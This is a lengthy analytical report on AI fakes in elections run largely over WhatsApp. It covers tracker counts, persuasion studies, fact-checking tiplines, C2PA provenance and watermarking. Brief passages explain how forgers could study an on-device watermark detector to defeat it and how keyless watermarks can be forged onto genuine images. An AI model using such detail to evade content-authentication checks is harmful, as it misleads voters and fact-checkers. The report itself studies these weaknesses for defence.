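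*The good, the bad, and the obscure* (Gulbrandsen, Just and Peters, 2026) combines data from two prominent tracking projects and sorts what people used AI for into seven practices: informing, campaigning, dissenting, disinforming, defaming, impostering and spoofing. The list reflects two separate questions, whether the speaker is authentic and whether the content is correct. A single category of "AI fakes" hides the difference between Khan's AI victory speech, which came from his own party but made a doubtful claim, and Bangladesh's invented voters, who were fake speakers but often made no factual claim.

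The warnings may have kept the counts low, but weak demand for hostile deepfakes seems at least as likely an explanation. Van Damme suggests that public awareness, platform policies and new laws may together have reduced the number of deepfakes, and she prefers too much preparation to too little. Her explanation is hard to test, because every country that voted in 2024 had heard the warnings. Most of the platforms published nothing about whether their measures worked, and India had few hostile deepfakes even though it had no ban like Brazil's.

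### What the trackers could not see

One objection is that all these counts include only cases that a journalist, a fact-checker or a platform noticed. Gulbrandsen and colleagues acknowledge this, describing their material as uses that "came to public attention". The counts would miss a deepfake that stayed in family groups on WhatsApp, or one so convincing that nobody questioned it.

The gap is probably widest in the countries covered here. Rest of World started an election tracker because other newsrooms were likely to focus on the United States, Britain and the European Union, according to GIJN's *How Rest of World Tracks AI Use in 2024 Elections* (2024). But the tracker launched on 16 April, after Bangladesh, Pakistan and Indonesia had voted. Van Damme also gives thin press coverage as one explanation for why some countries have few or no recorded incidents.

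Counts of AI content depend heavily on who is counting and how. The Brazilian project VigIA confirmed 1,423 AI items in ten weeks of the 2026 campaign, more than six times IPIE's total for the whole world in 2024. Video tools had improved by then, but VigIA also had a team searching for AI content every day and counted individual posts. The worldwide totals are better understood as counts of episodes that made the news. In those totals, a campaign that made millions of calls with a cloned voice might count the same as one obscure clip.

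If fact-checkers and journalists both miss what circulates in private chats, their agreement is not independent confirmation, and more counts of the same kind would not answer the sceptic. Meta's figure of less than 1% has the same weakness, because it is a share of the content fact-checkers examined and Meta cannot read private WhatsApp messages.

The donated chats from Uttar Pradesh answer part of the objection, because they show what arrived on people's phones whether or not anyone found it suspicious. The 1.1% estimate makes it unlikely that large numbers of AI pictures went unnoticed in ordinary groups there, but it does not cover video or audio.

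The Indonesian survey gives the sceptic some support. A tracker would have counted the two deepfakes in the survey as two items, although tens of millions of voters had probably come across each one.

A damaging fake of a national leader that reached millions of people would probably not have gone undetected, because the leader would have had good reason to expose it. This is less certain for a fake of an invented voter or a voice note that imitates a village candidate.

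### Why it is hard to persuade voters

Simon and Altay argue that political messages usually change nobody's mind, because voters come to an election with party loyalties, social identities and interests that another message rarely shifts. Even a large number of fakes would matter little if they changed nobody's mind either.

Their best evidence comes from American campaigns. Researchers combined 40 field experiments and estimated that advertising and campaign contact had, on average, no effect on people's choice of candidate in general elections. Nine new experiments they ran gave the same average. Another team showed 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political ads each over eight months and found only small effects on turnout.

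Simon and Altay argue that producing more falsehoods, or more convincing ones, would do little to overcome this resistance, because people have limited attention and anyone who wants misinformation can already find plenty. A crude fake is good enough if it supports what its audience already thinks. AI could also tailor a message to each reader, but in experiments with the language model GPT-4, the difference in persuasiveness between tailored and generic political messages was not statistically significant.

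Laboratory studies of deepfakes have more mixed results. In one study that Van Damme reviews, Dutch participants found a deepfake of a politician's speech less credible, on average, than a cheapfake. Other researchers she cites found that video made false stories more believable than text or audio did, especially for people who knew little about the subject. Those viewers were also more willing to share the story on WhatsApp. The technology may therefore have the most effect on voters who pay little attention to politics.

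Simon and Altay made much the same argument with Hugo Mercier in 2023, before the 2024 elections. The argument also fits several of the cases. Existing supporters of Zuma's party celebrated Trump's fake endorsement, for example, so the video probably won the party few votes in those groups.

It fits Pakistan's boycott fakes much less well, because the forger only had to make PTI supporters believe that Khan had made a decision that was his to make. Simon and Altay accept that people quickly revise their beliefs about plain facts when sources they trust agree, as they did when Queen Elizabeth II died, but write that AI can hardly make a source seem more trustworthy. A forger who clones a voice doesn't need to do that, because listeners already trust the person being imitated.

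The argument also depends on whether people can turn to news outlets they trust. Simon and Altay limit it to broadly democratic systems and acknowledge that AI content could have more effect where few other messages circulate. In Pakistan, broadcasters could not in practice say Khan's name, and the mobile networks were down on polling day. Kapoor and Narayanan similarly caution that their argument that demand matters more than supply may apply best to close, polarised races in which the leading parties can reach voters equally well.

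### Paying people to avoid WhatsApp media

Advertising experiments in the United States are only indirect evidence about WhatsApp. In *Misinformation Beyond Traditional Feeds*, Ventura, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) report an experiment on the app itself, run before Brazil's 2022 presidential election. They could not reasonably ask people to give up WhatsApp, which Brazilians need for work and family life, so they paid participants to avoid its pictures, videos and audio.

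Ventura, Majumdar and colleagues recruited adults through Facebook advertisements and enrolled 773, according to their slides, *Misinformation Exposure Beyond Traditional Feeds*. They divided the participants at random. One group switched off WhatsApp's automatic media downloads and agreed not to open any media for about three weeks, until three days after the vote. The control group did so for only three days. Participants sent screenshots of WhatsApp's storage figures so the researchers could check whether they had followed the rules.

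Afterwards, all participants saw eight headlines, four true and four false, and said which they had seen before and which they believed. The false ones were rumours that fact-checkers had examined during the campaign. Participants who had avoided media recalled fewer false headlines than the control group, a difference of 0.38 standard deviations. If scores followed a bell curve, that would move someone from the middle of the control group to about the 35th percentile.

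The result is good evidence that WhatsApp media exposed Brazilians to false rumours, and more so than to real news. Participants knew they were supposed to be avoiding media, so they might have under-reported what they had seen. But that would probably have lowered their recall of true stories just as much as their recall of false rumours, and recall of true stories fell considerably less.

Seeing fewer rumours did not, on average, make people better at telling true stories from false ones, nor did it change political polarisation. But participants who had been receiving political content on WhatsApp several times a day became better at identifying false rumours, while those who had rarely received any became worse. The researchers had not specified this comparison in advance, so it needs confirmation.

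In 2024, members of the team and new colleagues repeated the experiment before India's general election, South Africa's national election and Brazil's municipal elections. *Reducing Social Media Usage During Elections* reports that, for four weeks, some participants avoided WhatsApp media and others limited their time on the app to 10 minutes a day. In a seminar presentation, Ventura (2025) gave the limit as five minutes and reported that 2,220 people completed the study: 653 in India, 742 in South Africa and 825 in Brazil.

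The results were similar. Participants came across less misinformation and fewer uncivil political discussions but also missed political news. They did not get better at judging what was true, and their political attitudes did not change. They reported feeling better, particularly if they replaced WhatsApp with activities away from the phone.

### What those experiments imply about AI

Participants in these studies avoided nearly all media for a month, and their attitudes hardly changed. AI-made items were probably a small part of that media, so they are unlikely to have changed the average user's attitudes much over the same period.

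That is an inference, since neither experiment tested AI content separately. In September 2022 there was hardly any AI video for Brazilians to avoid. The media that participants gave up also included accurate news and attacks on both sides. If true and false stories pushed people in opposite directions, removing both could have produced no overall change.

The 2022 study could also have missed small effects. Ventura and Tucker (2025), in *Deactivation Experiments*, acknowledge that it had low statistical power. If its 773 participants were in two equal groups, a standard calculation gives it an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, or ten percentage points on a yes-or-no question that divided people evenly. The study would most likely have missed a shift of two points, which could decide a close election.

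Participants also kept talking to relatives and neighbours who had seen the videos, which would have reduced the difference between the groups. Some research does find that WhatsApp affects political views. A study from India suggests that belonging to political discussion groups can improve voters' knowledge but may also polarise their preferences, according to a summary by VoxDev, a development research site. Taking media away for a few weeks may have less effect than adding people to a new group, where they meet different people as well as different content.

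The experiments are least informative about false withdrawals. They measured polarisation and opinions over several weeks, whereas a fake boycott call is meant to lower turnout on a single day. A better test would compare turnout among people who did and did not receive such a message, but researchers could not ethically send one to voters before a real election.

### When the recording is real

Every count of fakes leaves out the liar's dividend, in which someone dismisses a genuine recording as AI-generated. Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron, the legal scholars who coined the term, argued in 2019 that the dividend would grow as the public learned more about deepfakes (quoted in Van Damme).

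A case from the Indian state of Tamil Nadu shows how hard such a dispute can be to settle. In April 2023, two short audio clips appeared on social media in which Palanivel Thiagarajan, then the state's finance minister, seemed to criticise his own party. In one, the speaker accused party figures of illegally amassing a fortune. Thiagarajan said the clips were fabricated. Rest of World had independent experts examine both. They could not reach a firm conclusion about the first clip, which was of poor quality, but judged the second authentic.

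If the experts were right, Thiagarajan had dismissed at least one genuine recording as a fake. It is less clear whether the denial helped him. In May he lost the finance ministry and became the state's information technology minister, but nobody can know how he would have fared if he had admitted the voice was his.

*The Liar's Dividend*, by Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno, reports five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned about real scandals and then read invented responses from the politicians involved. When the evidence was a written report, politicians who called the story misinformation kept more support than those who apologised or stayed silent. When participants could watch a video of the incident, the same denial largely failed.

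The Thiagarajan clips fall between these two conditions, because a voice recording is more direct than a written report but shows no face to check. The difference between text and video may have shrunk since the experiments, now that anyone can generate a realistic video from a line of text. A denial might work even better on WhatsApp, where a forwarded clip often gives no sign of who recorded it or where.

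In preferring too much preparation, Van Damme overlooks the harm that exaggerated forecasts can do by adding to the liar's dividend. Simon and Altay cite a meta-analysis of studies with more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries, who were good at spotting false news but tended to be too sceptical of true news. Warnings that any recording might be AI-generated could deepen that scepticism, which would benefit politicians with something to hide even in an election with very few deepfakes.

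## Tiplines that ask users to send in suspect media

Experts could test the Thiagarajan clips because copies had appeared on social media. When a recording circulates only in private chats, outsiders can't examine it unless a participant passes it on. Tiplines make that easy and leave the encryption intact, because someone who can already read the message forwards it to the fact-checking organisation.

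Software then compares the item with everything that arrived earlier. It can match pictures by their perceptual hashes, or fingerprints. It matches text by using a language model to turn each message into a list of numbers, with similar lists for messages that have similar meanings, even in different languages. If fact-checkers have already examined the item, the user gets their answer immediately; otherwise, a person has to look at it and the user hears back later.

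### India's Deepfakes Analysis Unit

A tipline specifically for suspected AI fakes opened in India in March 2024, less than a month before the general election began. The Misinformation Combat Alliance (MCA), whose members include Indian fact-checking organisations, created the Deepfakes Analysis Unit (DAU) to run it. Meta's *MCA’s WhatsApp Helpline* (2024) says the company's support for the project is in line with its pledge to counter deceptive AI content in that year's elections. Tattle, an Indian organisation that builds open-source tools against online harm, had two months to set up the system, according to its *Annual Report*.

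The tipline accepts audio and video but not still images, so it covers the formats left out of the Uttar Pradesh count of donated images. It began in English, Hindi, Tamil and Telugu, with 12 media organisations as fact-checking partners.

In *Year of elections*, Pamposh Raina describes how the unit she heads examines a clip. A chatbot takes the file and offers the user short lessons in spotting synthetic media. Staff then review the clip and, if they suspect AI, run it through several detection tools. If at least three tools indicate AI manipulation, the unit asks outside forensic experts to analyze the clip. It then publishes a report and sends it to the user.

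Requiring three tools to agree guards against false alarms but lets some fakes through. Suppose the unit ran five tools whose errors were independent. If each wrongly flagged one genuine recording in ten, three or more would flag the same genuine recording less than 1% of the time. But if each tool caught only 40% of the fakes in some language, the rule would catch only about a third of them. In practice the errors are not independent, since the same background music can confuse several tools at once. Tattle's *What is the DAU* (2026) acknowledges that the tools can also contradict one another.

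The unit judges whether someone used AI to make or alter a clip, but not whether the clip's claims are true. For a cheapfake such as the edited Amit Shah speech, it relies on its partners' fact-checks and passes them on to users.

Shortly after the election, Raina reported that the unit had received and reviewed "hundreds" of different audio and video files, mostly videos. She did not give an exact number or say what share was made with AI. That share was probably well under half, because she had told Context during the voting that most of the manipulated content people flagged was made with simple methods, and that only some of it had an AI element.

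### Why cloned voices outnumbered full video fakes

Synthetic soundtracks take less work to make than AI-altered faces, which may be why the unit saw more of them, though Raina does not give a reason. A forger can keep real footage and replace only the voice, as the makers of the Bollywood fakes did. Matching the lips to the new words requires another tool, and in 2024 the results in Indian languages were often poor.

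The way the unit gathers material may also have affected the balance between audio and video. People are more likely to send in a video that looks suspicious because the lips do not match the words, and a standalone voice note has no such visual clue.

The unit's observations are hard to compare with other counts because of how it uses the word "cheapfake". The definition in Deepfakes Analysis Unit's *Who are we?* allows for limited use of AI, and Raina applies the word to videos that combine a synthetic voice with real pictures. BOOM counted voice clones as AI-generated content, so the same clip could be a cheapfake in one organisation's records and an AI fake in the other's.

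### The unit after the election

The tipline added Urdu, Marathi and Bengali in December 2024, according to a news log by Tattle (2026). By February 2025, more than 10,000 people had used the chatbot, including fact-checkers and people outside India. That figure counts users, not clips, and the unit's later volumes are unknown. Its workload has probably grown, since AI content featured in 20.5% of BOOM's fact-checks in 2025 (219 of 1,067), more than double the 2024 share, according to Outlook India's *Manufacturing Reality*.

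When the unit traced synthetic voices to ElevenLabs, the company banned a series of users, Raina reports. Bans do not remove clips that are already circulating, but they might make new ones harder to produce.

The unit's website lists Meta as its supporter but does not say how much Meta pays. Tattle's accounts show income of about $143,000 from all its projects in the year to February 2025, so it cannot have earned more than about that from its technical work on the tipline that year. The cost of the unit's own staff is not public.

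The unit was still active in March 2026, when Raina spoke as its head at the Stimson Center's *Truth or Tech* (2026), an event on AI audio. By then it belonged to the Trusted Information Alliance, whose website invites people to report suspected deepfakes to the unit. Tattle has prepared the unit's data for public release, which could let outsiders calculate what share of the submissions involved AI.

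### What Indian tiplines revealed in 2019 and 2021

The best measurements of what tiplines catch predate the unit and cover text and images, not audio or video. Around India's 2019 general election, the media start-up PROTO ran a WhatsApp tipline, Checkpoint, which received 157,995 messages in four months. *Tiplines to Combat Misinformation on Encrypted Platforms* (Kazemi, Garimella and colleagues, 2021) compared these with messages from the public political groups that Garimella and Eckles had joined.

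The tipline received 67% of the images that people had shared at least 100 times in those groups, and 23% of the text messages shared that often. The share for texts was low, but it was still higher than the roughly 10% (12 of 119) that matched a published fact-check or a post examined in one. Fact-checkers who relied on public social media were missing much of what circulated on WhatsApp.

The most-shared images also tended to reach the tipline early. About half of all images that appeared in both the tipline and the public groups were in the groups first, but around 80% of the most-shared tenth reached the tipline first. Some of these may have circulated earlier in public groups that the researchers had not joined, but fact-checkers would still have had a copy before much of the sharing happened.

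Kazemi and colleagues calculated that 38.9% of image shares in the groups came after someone had sent the image to the tipline. Tipline submissions could have prevented at most these shares, and only if fact-checkers had answered instantly and something, such as automatic matching on people's phones, had then stopped every further share.

The same rumours often appeared in more than one language. A journalist found 257 clusters of similar messages that made a checkable claim, and 54 of them, about a fifth, were multilingual. The largest election rumour told voters whose names were missing from the electoral roll to demand a "challenge vote". It arrived 2,121 times, in 213 versions and five languages. The true share of multilingual rumours may be higher, because the matching software worked better in English and Hindi than in the other languages.

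In 2021 six Indian fact-checking organisations ran tiplines around elections in four states and the territory of Puducherry. *WhatsApp Tiplines and Multilingual Claims in the 2021 Indian Assembly Elections* (Shahi and Hale, 2025) covers 580 text claims in English, Hindi and Telugu. Shahi and Hale found similar concerns across languages. More of the claims were about the pandemic (215) than the elections (143).

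### Few users and slow answers

Very few people use tiplines. Even if all 10,000 of the DAU's early users had been in India, they would have been only one in 40,000 of the country's WhatsApp users. The 580 claims from 2021 came from 451 users. Only 59 of them sent more than one claim, and none had claims checked by more than one organisation.

Tiplines also receive many messages that they don't end up fact-checking. About 66% of the 2021 claims received no verdict, usually because they were out of scope or lacked enough detail. One user, for example, asked for the capital of India. Staff have to sort through these messages to find possible fakes.

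Answers to new claims took an average of 2.92 days in 2021, and about 94% came within four days. The averages ranged from 2.15 days for English to 3.2 for Telugu. (Weighted by the number of claims, these language figures imply an overall average nearer 2.6 days, so the exact delay is uncertain.)

Interest in a rumour peaks much sooner. In 2019, half the submissions about a typical claim arrived within about five hours. If the pattern was similar in 2021, many people asked about a new claim days before there was an answer. The system works better for people who ask later, because about three-quarters of the submissions in the 2019 clusters were exact duplicates, which software could answer immediately once someone had checked the first copy.

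A delay of two or three days would make a tipline useless against a clip like Pakistan's boycott audio, which appeared the evening before the vote. The DAU's forensic step could take longer than checking a text rumour, though Raina gives no average time.

### Compressed voices in under-represented languages

Audio is the hardest material for the unit to judge. After discussions with Raina, Singh (2025) reported in *Audio Spoof Detection for Indian setting* that Indian fact-checkers found fake audio a more urgent problem than visual deepfakes. Audio has no visual clues, such as a blurred mouth, and WhatsApp's compression discards some of the fine detail that might help a detector find signs of AI. Each time someone plays a clip aloud and records it again, the sound gets worse.

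Witness runs a service that connects journalists with forensic experts. *TRIED*, by anlen and Wojciak, draws on the service's cases from March 2023 to April 2025 and reports that detectors worked best on clear recordings of one speaker. Loud music obscured the evidence in a clip that supposedly featured Georgia's president, and overlapping voices hindered the analysis of an alleged phone call between an Indian politician and an influencer. A detector may also misjudge an entire recording if a forger mixes real and cloned voices.

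The Indian call may be the one that circulated just before Delhi voted in May 2024. Two detection tools classified that recording as AI-generated, according to BOOM's *2024 Elections Report*. If it is the same call, the experts were less certain than the tools' agreement suggested.

Language also makes detection harder, because detectors learn from examples and have fewer in most Indian languages than in English. In Cambodia, some tools could not analyse a leaked clip because they did not support Khmer, according to Tech Policy Press' *Five Real-World Failures Expose Need for Effective Detection of AI-Generated Media*. In India, tools still performed inconsistently across languages in late 2025, according to Shaikh's *Inside India's Attempt to Tame Deepfakes* (2025).

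These individual cases and general observations show that detectors fail, but not how often they fail on, for example, a forwarded voice note in Telugu. Better training data should help. *IndicFake Meets SAFARI-LLM* introduced a collection of 4.2 million audio samples in English and 17 Indian languages. But developers also need noisy, compressed examples. In research cited by anlen and Wojciak, open-source detectors improved significantly after retraining on deepfakes that had circulated online.

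Experts can also compare a suspect voice with verified recordings of the same person. This could work well for Narendra Modi, who has thousands of hours of recorded speech, but less well for a village candidate with few recordings.

Proving a recording genuine is even harder. When a vice-presidential candidate in Ghana dismissed a real video of his own speech as a deepfake, Witness's experts confirmed that it was authentic but struggled to show why. A detector that finds no sign of AI may have missed it. Tiplines are therefore better at exposing fakes than at countering the liar's dividend, the advantage people gain by dismissing real recordings as fake.

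### The route back to the group

A tipline's answer, even when quick and correct, goes only to the person who asked. Its operators usually cannot tell which group a clip came from, and they have no way to post there. The DAU also publishes its findings on its website and in a WhatsApp channel, but these reach only people who visit or follow them.

The rest of the group will see the tipline's answer only if the user forwards it. Shahi and Hale cite research in which people who received a correction from someone close to them often passed it on, so forwarding might work in a family group. Members of partisan groups, as in South Africa, may reject the correction. Hardly anyone posted corrections in the Jharkhand village's groups.

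Kazemi and colleagues defend tiplines mainly as a way to find out what is circulating. About a quarter of the clusters of similar images sent to the Checkpoint tipline matched images in the monitored public groups. The researchers infer that some of the rest came from small groups and one-to-one chats, though others may have come from Facebook or public groups outside the sample. Three of the five researchers worked for Meedan, which made Checkpoint's software, but the team tested the tipline against messages that others had collected separately.

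Data donation can also show what circulates in private groups, and it gives a better estimate of how common fakes are. But the tool used in Uttar Pradesh excluded one-to-one chats, and the researchers analysed the messages after the election. A tipline can receive a voice note from a one-to-one chat on the day it starts to spread, while the politician it imitates still has time to deny it.

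## Provenance data and watermarks on encrypted apps

A tipline depends on someone being suspicious enough to forward a clip. Provenance data and watermarks could also help people who suspect nothing, because the tool that makes a picture or recording adds them, and software can check for them later. Provenance data is attached to a file and records how someone made it and with what tool. A watermark is a signal in the picture or sound itself. WhatsApp's compression usually destroys provenance data. Watermarks can survive compression, but putting a detector on every phone would let forgers study it and learn to defeat it.

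### How a file gets its credentials

The main standard for provenance data comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose steering committee includes Adobe, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The coalition calls its signed records Content Credentials. A C2PA explainer gives the example of Alice, who sends her friend Bob a video containing alarming allegations. Bob's app reads the video's credentials and shows him which organisation published it and that nobody has changed it since.

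To produce such a record, the software that makes or edits the video goes through four steps:

1. It writes "assertions", which are statements about the file. C2PA (2025) requires one that lists actions, such as "created" or "edited". This assertion can also record that an AI system carried them out.
2. It calculates a hash of the video, which any alteration would change, and stores it in another compulsory assertion called the "hard binding".
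3. It lists all the assertions in a "claim" and signs the claim with a secret key.
4. It packs the assertions, claim and signature into a "manifest" and usually embeds this in the video file.

Bob's app recalculates the hash and compares it with the one in the manifest. It then checks the signature and whether the signer's certificate comes from an authority on C2PA's trust list. These certificates go to makers of hardware and software, so a signature normally identifies a camera or program rather than the person using it. Publishers can add their names in a separate signed statement, according to *Frequently Asked Questions on C2PA Content Credentials* (2026), a guide from IPTC, a technical standards body for the news industry.

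The possible results follow from the rules in C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the technical specification:

| What happened to the file | What a verifier reports |
|---|---|
| Nobody changed it, and the trust list covers the signer | Matching hash, trusted signer |
| Nobody changed it, but the trust list does not cover the signer | Matching hash, untrusted signer |
| Someone changed it and left the manifest in place | Hash mismatch, so the credentials are invalid |
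| Someone removed the manifest | No credentials, unless the verifier can find a copy elsewhere |

None of these results shows whether the content is true. Imran Khan's AI victory speech could have carried valid credentials despite its doubtful claim of a two-thirds majority.

Credentials could have helped listeners tell the party's authorised clone of Khan's voice from the forged call for a boycott, which an AI detector could not do. A signature from the party would have shown which recording it had released, if the signature survived forwarding and listeners knew to look for it.

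### What WhatsApp does to the credentials

When Alice sends a video in the ordinary way, WhatsApp compresses it on her phone before encrypting it. The video looks much the same, but the file's data changes, so the hash in the manifest no longer matches. If the app copied the manifest into the new file, Bob's verifier would report invalid credentials even though nobody had tampered with the video. IPTC acknowledges that these tools cannot distinguish malicious changes from innocent ones. More likely, the app discards the manifest along with the file's other metadata, and Bob's verifier finds no credentials to check.

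WhatsApp calculates its own hash after compressing and encrypting the video. The hash therefore shows that the recipient's phone downloaded what the sender's phone uploaded, but not where the sender got the video.

The available tests are old and cover photographs. Jake Ludington (2023), a technology writer, found that WhatsApp removed all metadata from photos even when he sent them in high definition. Telegram also compresses images sent as photos and removes the camera's data. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a paper on controlling AI agents, says that messaging platforms strip C2PA manifests, but it cites C2PA's own documents rather than a new test. No published test seems to follow a signed video or voice note through current versions of either app. Ordinary video messages are unlikely to keep valid credentials, because compression alone breaks the hash.

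Sending the video as a document avoids the problem. Citizen Evidence Lab's *Sending encrypted photos while preserving metadata* (2020) recommends this method to human rights investigators who need to keep a photo's original data. The file arrives unchanged, so the manifest is intact and the hash still matches. Bob could save the file and open it in a separate verifier. But if one person passes it on as an ordinary video, everyone after them gets a copy without valid credentials.

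There is one sign that WhatsApp can deliver credentials in ordinary-looking messages. According to *C2PA metadata*, a help page for Adobe's marketing software, credentials persist in images that businesses send through WhatsApp. These images probably bypass the compression on a sender's phone. A party might therefore be able to send authorised synthetic media through a business account with its credentials intact, at least to the first recipient.

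WhatsApp could also repair the credentials itself. C2PA's rules allow software to check an existing manifest, change the file and sign a new manifest that names the original as its "parent". Alice's app could do this before encrypting the video. This would raise two engineering problems that encryption does not cause. Bob would have to trust her app's check of the original, which his phone would never receive, and WhatsApp would have to protect the signing keys, because anyone who extracted one could sign false records.

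### Platforms that can read every post also miss the marks

Indicator, a publication about digital deception, tested how well five platforms that don't have WhatsApp's encryption problem recognised AI content. For its March 2026 audit, it posted more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67% of the AI content they received, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 images. Every platform except Instagram had improved since October 2025, when Indicator found labels on 169 of 516 posts.

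The failures were partly due to incompatible formats. According to IPTC, Instagram seemed to check for an older AI tag but not for C2PA credentials, while LinkedIn did the reverse. Pinterest checked for both but could not interpret the more complex credentials that Google used.

The audit did not include WhatsApp or Telegram. WhatsApp channels and Telegram channels and groups are not end-to-end encrypted, so Meta and Telegram could run similar checks on their servers. But given Instagram's result, there is little reason to expect Meta to do much better on WhatsApp channels without further work.

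### Hiding a mark in the picture or sound

A watermark does not depend on metadata, so an app can discard the manifest without affecting the watermark. Google's SynthID had marked more than 100 billion images and videos and 60,000 years of audio by May 2026, according to Tech Newsday's *Google scales AI detection efforts with AI watermarking tech SynthID* (2026).

*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes the version for pictures. An encoder network makes small changes to a finished image, and a decoder network looks for them. The developers train the pair to tell marked images from unmarked ones with as few mistakes as possible, while keeping the visible difference below a set limit. They also compress, crop or otherwise alter the images during training so that the networks learn marks that survive ordinary handling.

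Watermarks involve a trade-off between invisibility, durability and the amount of data they carry. A stronger mark survives more damage but is easier to see. A mark that contains a long code, perhaps identifying the model that made the image, is harder to recover after damage than one that only labels it as AI. Compression makes the trade-off harder to manage because it discards details that people are unlikely to notice, which is where an invisible mark has to be hidden.

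*From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats, puts the robustness of SynthID's image watermarks at more than 99% under common edits. But a picture on WhatsApp might be compressed, screenshotted, cropped and then compressed again. There seem to be no published survival rates for watermarks in video and speech at messaging-app quality.

The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, warned that SynthID could be unreliable on heavily compressed files, and its staff saw the detector fail on a photo of a screen showing a Google AI image (EBU, 2026). It also cites a Reuters analysis in which Meta's detector missed some of the company's own AI images after they were cropped.

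The lack of figures for audio matters most here, because many of the best-known fakes in these elections combined a cloned voice with real footage. Any watermark would be in the soundtrack, so a detector that examined only the picture would miss it. A voice note might also lose its watermark when someone plays it aloud and records it on another phone.

Forgers in 2024 were also unlikely to use tools that left such marks. *AI Watermarking* (2026), a policy paper, identified only Google, Meta and Amazon as having deployed invisible watermarks by September 2025. OpenAI adopted SynthID in 2026. The fake Biden video in South Africa carried only a visible logo. A logo survives compression well, but anyone can crop it out if it is near the edge.

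### When the detector is wrong

Watermark detectors can also flag genuine media, and may do so more often than their developers claim. *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (Dao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven text and three image watermarks. In the worst cases, detectors with an advertised false-alarm rate of 1% wrongly flagged more than 40% of the content in a test.

One cause is the secret key that determines each watermark's pattern. Many guarantees hold only on average across possible keys, but a company normally chooses one key and uses it for everything. Suppose a detector never flags genuine content with nine keys in ten, but flags 10% of it with the tenth. The average error rate is 1%, but users of a company that chose the tenth key would face a rate of 10%.

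Another cause is that developers set the detector's threshold using one collection of genuine material and then apply it to different material. Dao and colleagues tested SynthID's text watermark, not its image watermark, so their results do not show the image watermark's error rate on WhatsApp pictures. But they found high error rates for another image watermark on screenshots of web pages, and screenshots are common in chats. Requiring stronger evidence before flagging content can fix the problem with keys, and for most of the watermarks they tested, detectors would then miss only slightly more AI content.

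Some marks are also easy to forge. *aiAuthZ* notes that a widely used open-source watermarking library has no secret key, so anyone can add its mark to a genuine picture. A politician could then dismiss an embarrassing photograph as AI-generated and cite the mark as proof, an example of the liar's dividend.

### Four places to check

Encryption rules out checks of private messages on WhatsApp's servers, but there are four other places where software could add or look for marks.

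| Place | Who learns what | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The generator, which marks its output | The AI company sees the request if the tool runs on its servers. Recipients learn nothing until someone checks for the mark. | Anything made with tools that add no mark |
| The sender's app | The sender and, if the app adds a note, the recipients. WhatsApp need not learn anything. | Files that have already lost their credentials, and senders using modified apps |
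| The recipient's app | Only the recipient, if the app sends nothing back | Credentials lost in compression, and phones that cannot run the check |
| A remote lookup | The service receives the file or a fingerprint of it, and often knows who is asking | Files nobody thinks to check, and marks the service cannot read |

The sender's app is the best place to read credentials, because it has the file before compression. It could attach a short label such as "AI-generated" to the encrypted message, much as WhatsApp messages already carry a forwarding counter. This works only if the sender's file still has its credentials, and many people will forward clips from other platforms that may have removed them. LinkedIn, for example, shows an icon on images with credentials but strips the credentials from the image it displays, according to IPTC.

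Google seems to be preparing to let recipients check how an image was made in Google Messages, the texting app on many Android phones. In June 2026, PhoneArena reported that unreleased code in the app would read an image's C2PA credentials and show one of about 18 descriptions, such as "Media captured with a camera", in its "View details" menu. The feature was not working at the time. Users would also have to open the menu themselves, so it might not help someone who had no doubts about a picture.

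The range of descriptions could prevent the mistake Meta made when it put "Made with AI" labels on genuine photos from a former White House photographer and a cricket team. Routine Photoshop edits had left AI tags in the files. The tags correctly recorded that someone had used a tool with AI features, but viewers could easily have concluded from the label that the whole scene was invented.

A phone can check a C2PA signature without weakening the system, because C2PA's rules and the signer's public key are already public. But if every phone contained a watermark detector, a forger could extract it, study how it worked and test altered copies until one passed. Gowal and colleagues found it sufficient to protect SynthID against attackers with limited access and computing power, and they suggest limiting how many queries a detector accepts. A company can enforce such a limit much more easily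 on its own server than on a forger's phone.

A phone can check provenance credentials safely and privately, but sending a file in the ordinary way removes them. Watermarks are more likely to survive, but their detectors are safest on a server, so users would have to send private pictures there to have them checked.

### Asking a remote service

Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* explains that signed-in users can already check a file remotely by uploading it to Gemini, the company's AI assistant, which looks for SynthID and Content Credentials. Someone who checks a picture from a family chat this way shows Google both the picture and the account used to check it. The chat's encryption still works, since the recipient chose to share the picture, but the other members of the chat did not choose to share it with Google.

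These services also make mistakes. Lead Stories (2026), a fact-checking site, found that Gemini was mixing up SynthID results for different files in the same chat. Google told the site on 16 July that it had fixed the problem.

It can be hard to know which detector to use, because many recognise only marks from their own company's tools. In August 2026, Indicator and Witness examined 13 companies that make AI generators or offer generative features. Seven did not appear to have a dedicated public detector, and only one of the other six had a detector that recognised every image from its own company's tool. These detectors are more useful to a fact-checker at a tipline, who might try six websites, than to a voter, who is unlikely to do so before reacting to a voice note.

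Remote services can also recover lost credentials. The publisher stores a copy of the manifest in an online database, and a surviving watermark or a fingerprint of the image helps a verifier find it. C2PA calls this link a "soft binding". A soft binding could reconnect a compressed WhatsApp video with its original manifest, but the current rules require verifiers to query every registered watermarking company's service. Depending on what the verifier sends, checking one private picture could expose information about it to many companies.

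### Matching pictures that fact-checkers have already debunked

A phone could also check for known falsehoods rather than signs of AI. Shahi and Hale describe a 2020 proposal for this by Reis and colleagues, who had found that false images kept circulating in WhatsApp groups after fact-checkers had debunked them. Fact-checkers would produce a list of perceptual hashes, or fingerprints, of debunked images. The app would download the list, compare incoming images with it and warn the user of a match. WhatsApp would not need to see the image or know that it matched.

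This would catch cheapfakes as well as AI fakes, which matters because cheapfakes were much more common in these elections. It would also reach people who would never contact a tipline. But it could do nothing about a new fake until fact-checkers had received and examined a copy, the same delay that limits tiplines.

The main objection is that the same system could be used for surveillance. The app would have no information about why a fingerprint was on the list, so a government that controlled the list could add a protest poster or a photograph of police violence. In Pakistan in 2024, pictures of Imran Khan would have been an obvious target. A small change to the software could also turn a private warning into a report to the authorities.

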